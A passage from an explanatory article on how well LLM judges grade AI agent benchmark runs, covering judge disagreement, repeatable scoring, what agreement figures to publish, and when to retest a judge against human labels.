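Browser Use, which sells browser agents, published a similar test of its own data. In *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, Zunic describes giving 104 finished runs by GPT-5.5 to 11 judges. The most lenient judge passed 83.7% of the runs and the strictest passed 62.5%, a difference of 22 runs. All 11 judges passed 48 runs and failed 9, and they disagreed on the other 47.

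Some of these disagreements came from ambiguous tasks. In one, the agent had to visit a recommended page and report how many followers a top contributor had. The recommendations were behind a login, so the agent used another public page and reported a correct count for a contributor there. Five judges passed it and six failed it. A better judge can't settle this kind of case, because the task doesn't specify whether a substitute is acceptable.

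Zunic addresses this by asking the judge for a score from 0 to 100, running it three times and taking the median. Across four gradings of the same runs, with changes to a setting that shouldn't matter, the pass rate varied by 20 points but the average score varied by only half a point. Zunic's method makes the result more repeatable, as he says, but not more correct. Browser Use has human labels for the 104 runs but doesn't publish how well any judge matched them, so readers can't tell whether 62.5% or 83.7% is closer to the truth.

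### What to report about a grader

A benchmark helps readers most by publishing the four counts behind its agreement figures for each agent: runs that the judge and the human both passed, runs that only the judge passed (false passes), runs that only the human passed (false fails), and runs that both failed. Readers can then calculate any measure they prefer, correct the score and see how few failed runs the specificity is based on. They can also catch mistakes. For example, one table in *iOSWorld* gives the human pass rate on the 128 runs as 35.2%, but the published errors for two judges each imply 52 passes, or 40.6%.

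Arawjo and Fiedler each propose a checklist for the rest. Between them, they ask for:

- the judge's exact model version, prompt and settings;
- how the builder chose the labelled runs, and whether anyone used them to tune the judge;
- who labelled the runs, how often they agreed and how they combined their verdicts;
- whether the score is raw or corrected, and by which method;
- an interval, with a statement of which sources of uncertainty it includes.

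The builder of an agent benchmark should also report what evidence the judge received, since that can change the judge's verdicts as much as the choice of model does. If the corrected score has an interval as wide as the transcript judge's, the builder should report the result from the human-labelled sample instead.

Builders should measure a judge's agreement with people on each criterion as well as on the overall verdict, because a judge that is accurate on one criterion can be poor on another. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people labelled every step of desktop agents' runs. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the human label on whether a subgoal was complete at the end of a run for 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% for a second person. It was much worse at recognising whether a subgoal was possible, with an F1, averaged over both answers, of 61.9% against 91.6%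 for people.

### When to test the grader again

The judge needs retesting after any change to its model, prompt, evidence or settings. This takes little extra work, because the builder can test the new version on runs that people have already labelled. Even a setting that should improve the judge can make it worse. In *OSWorld-Pro*, people called a subgoal impossible in 15.3% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and only 5.1% at the highest reasoning setting.

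Adding a new agent takes more work, because people have to label some of its runs to check how well the judge grades them; labels from earlier agents aren't enough. When Jang and colleagues labelled 32 runs each from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the judge's kappa was 0.49 and 0.60, down from 0.77 for Opus 4.6. Part of the drop may be chance, since 75% agreement on 32 runs is consistent with a true rate from 58% to 87%. They also note that only one person labelled each of the new runs. But the judge's pass rate was about 6 percentage points below the human pass rate for both new agents, compared with under 2 points below for Opus, and that difference would matter in a close ranking.

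New kinds of task need fresh labels too. On the Opus runs, the *iOSWorld* judge made three errors on single-app tasks, all false passes, and five on multi-app tasks, all false fails. If the builder added more multi-app tasks, the judge would probably understate scores by more than it did in the original test.
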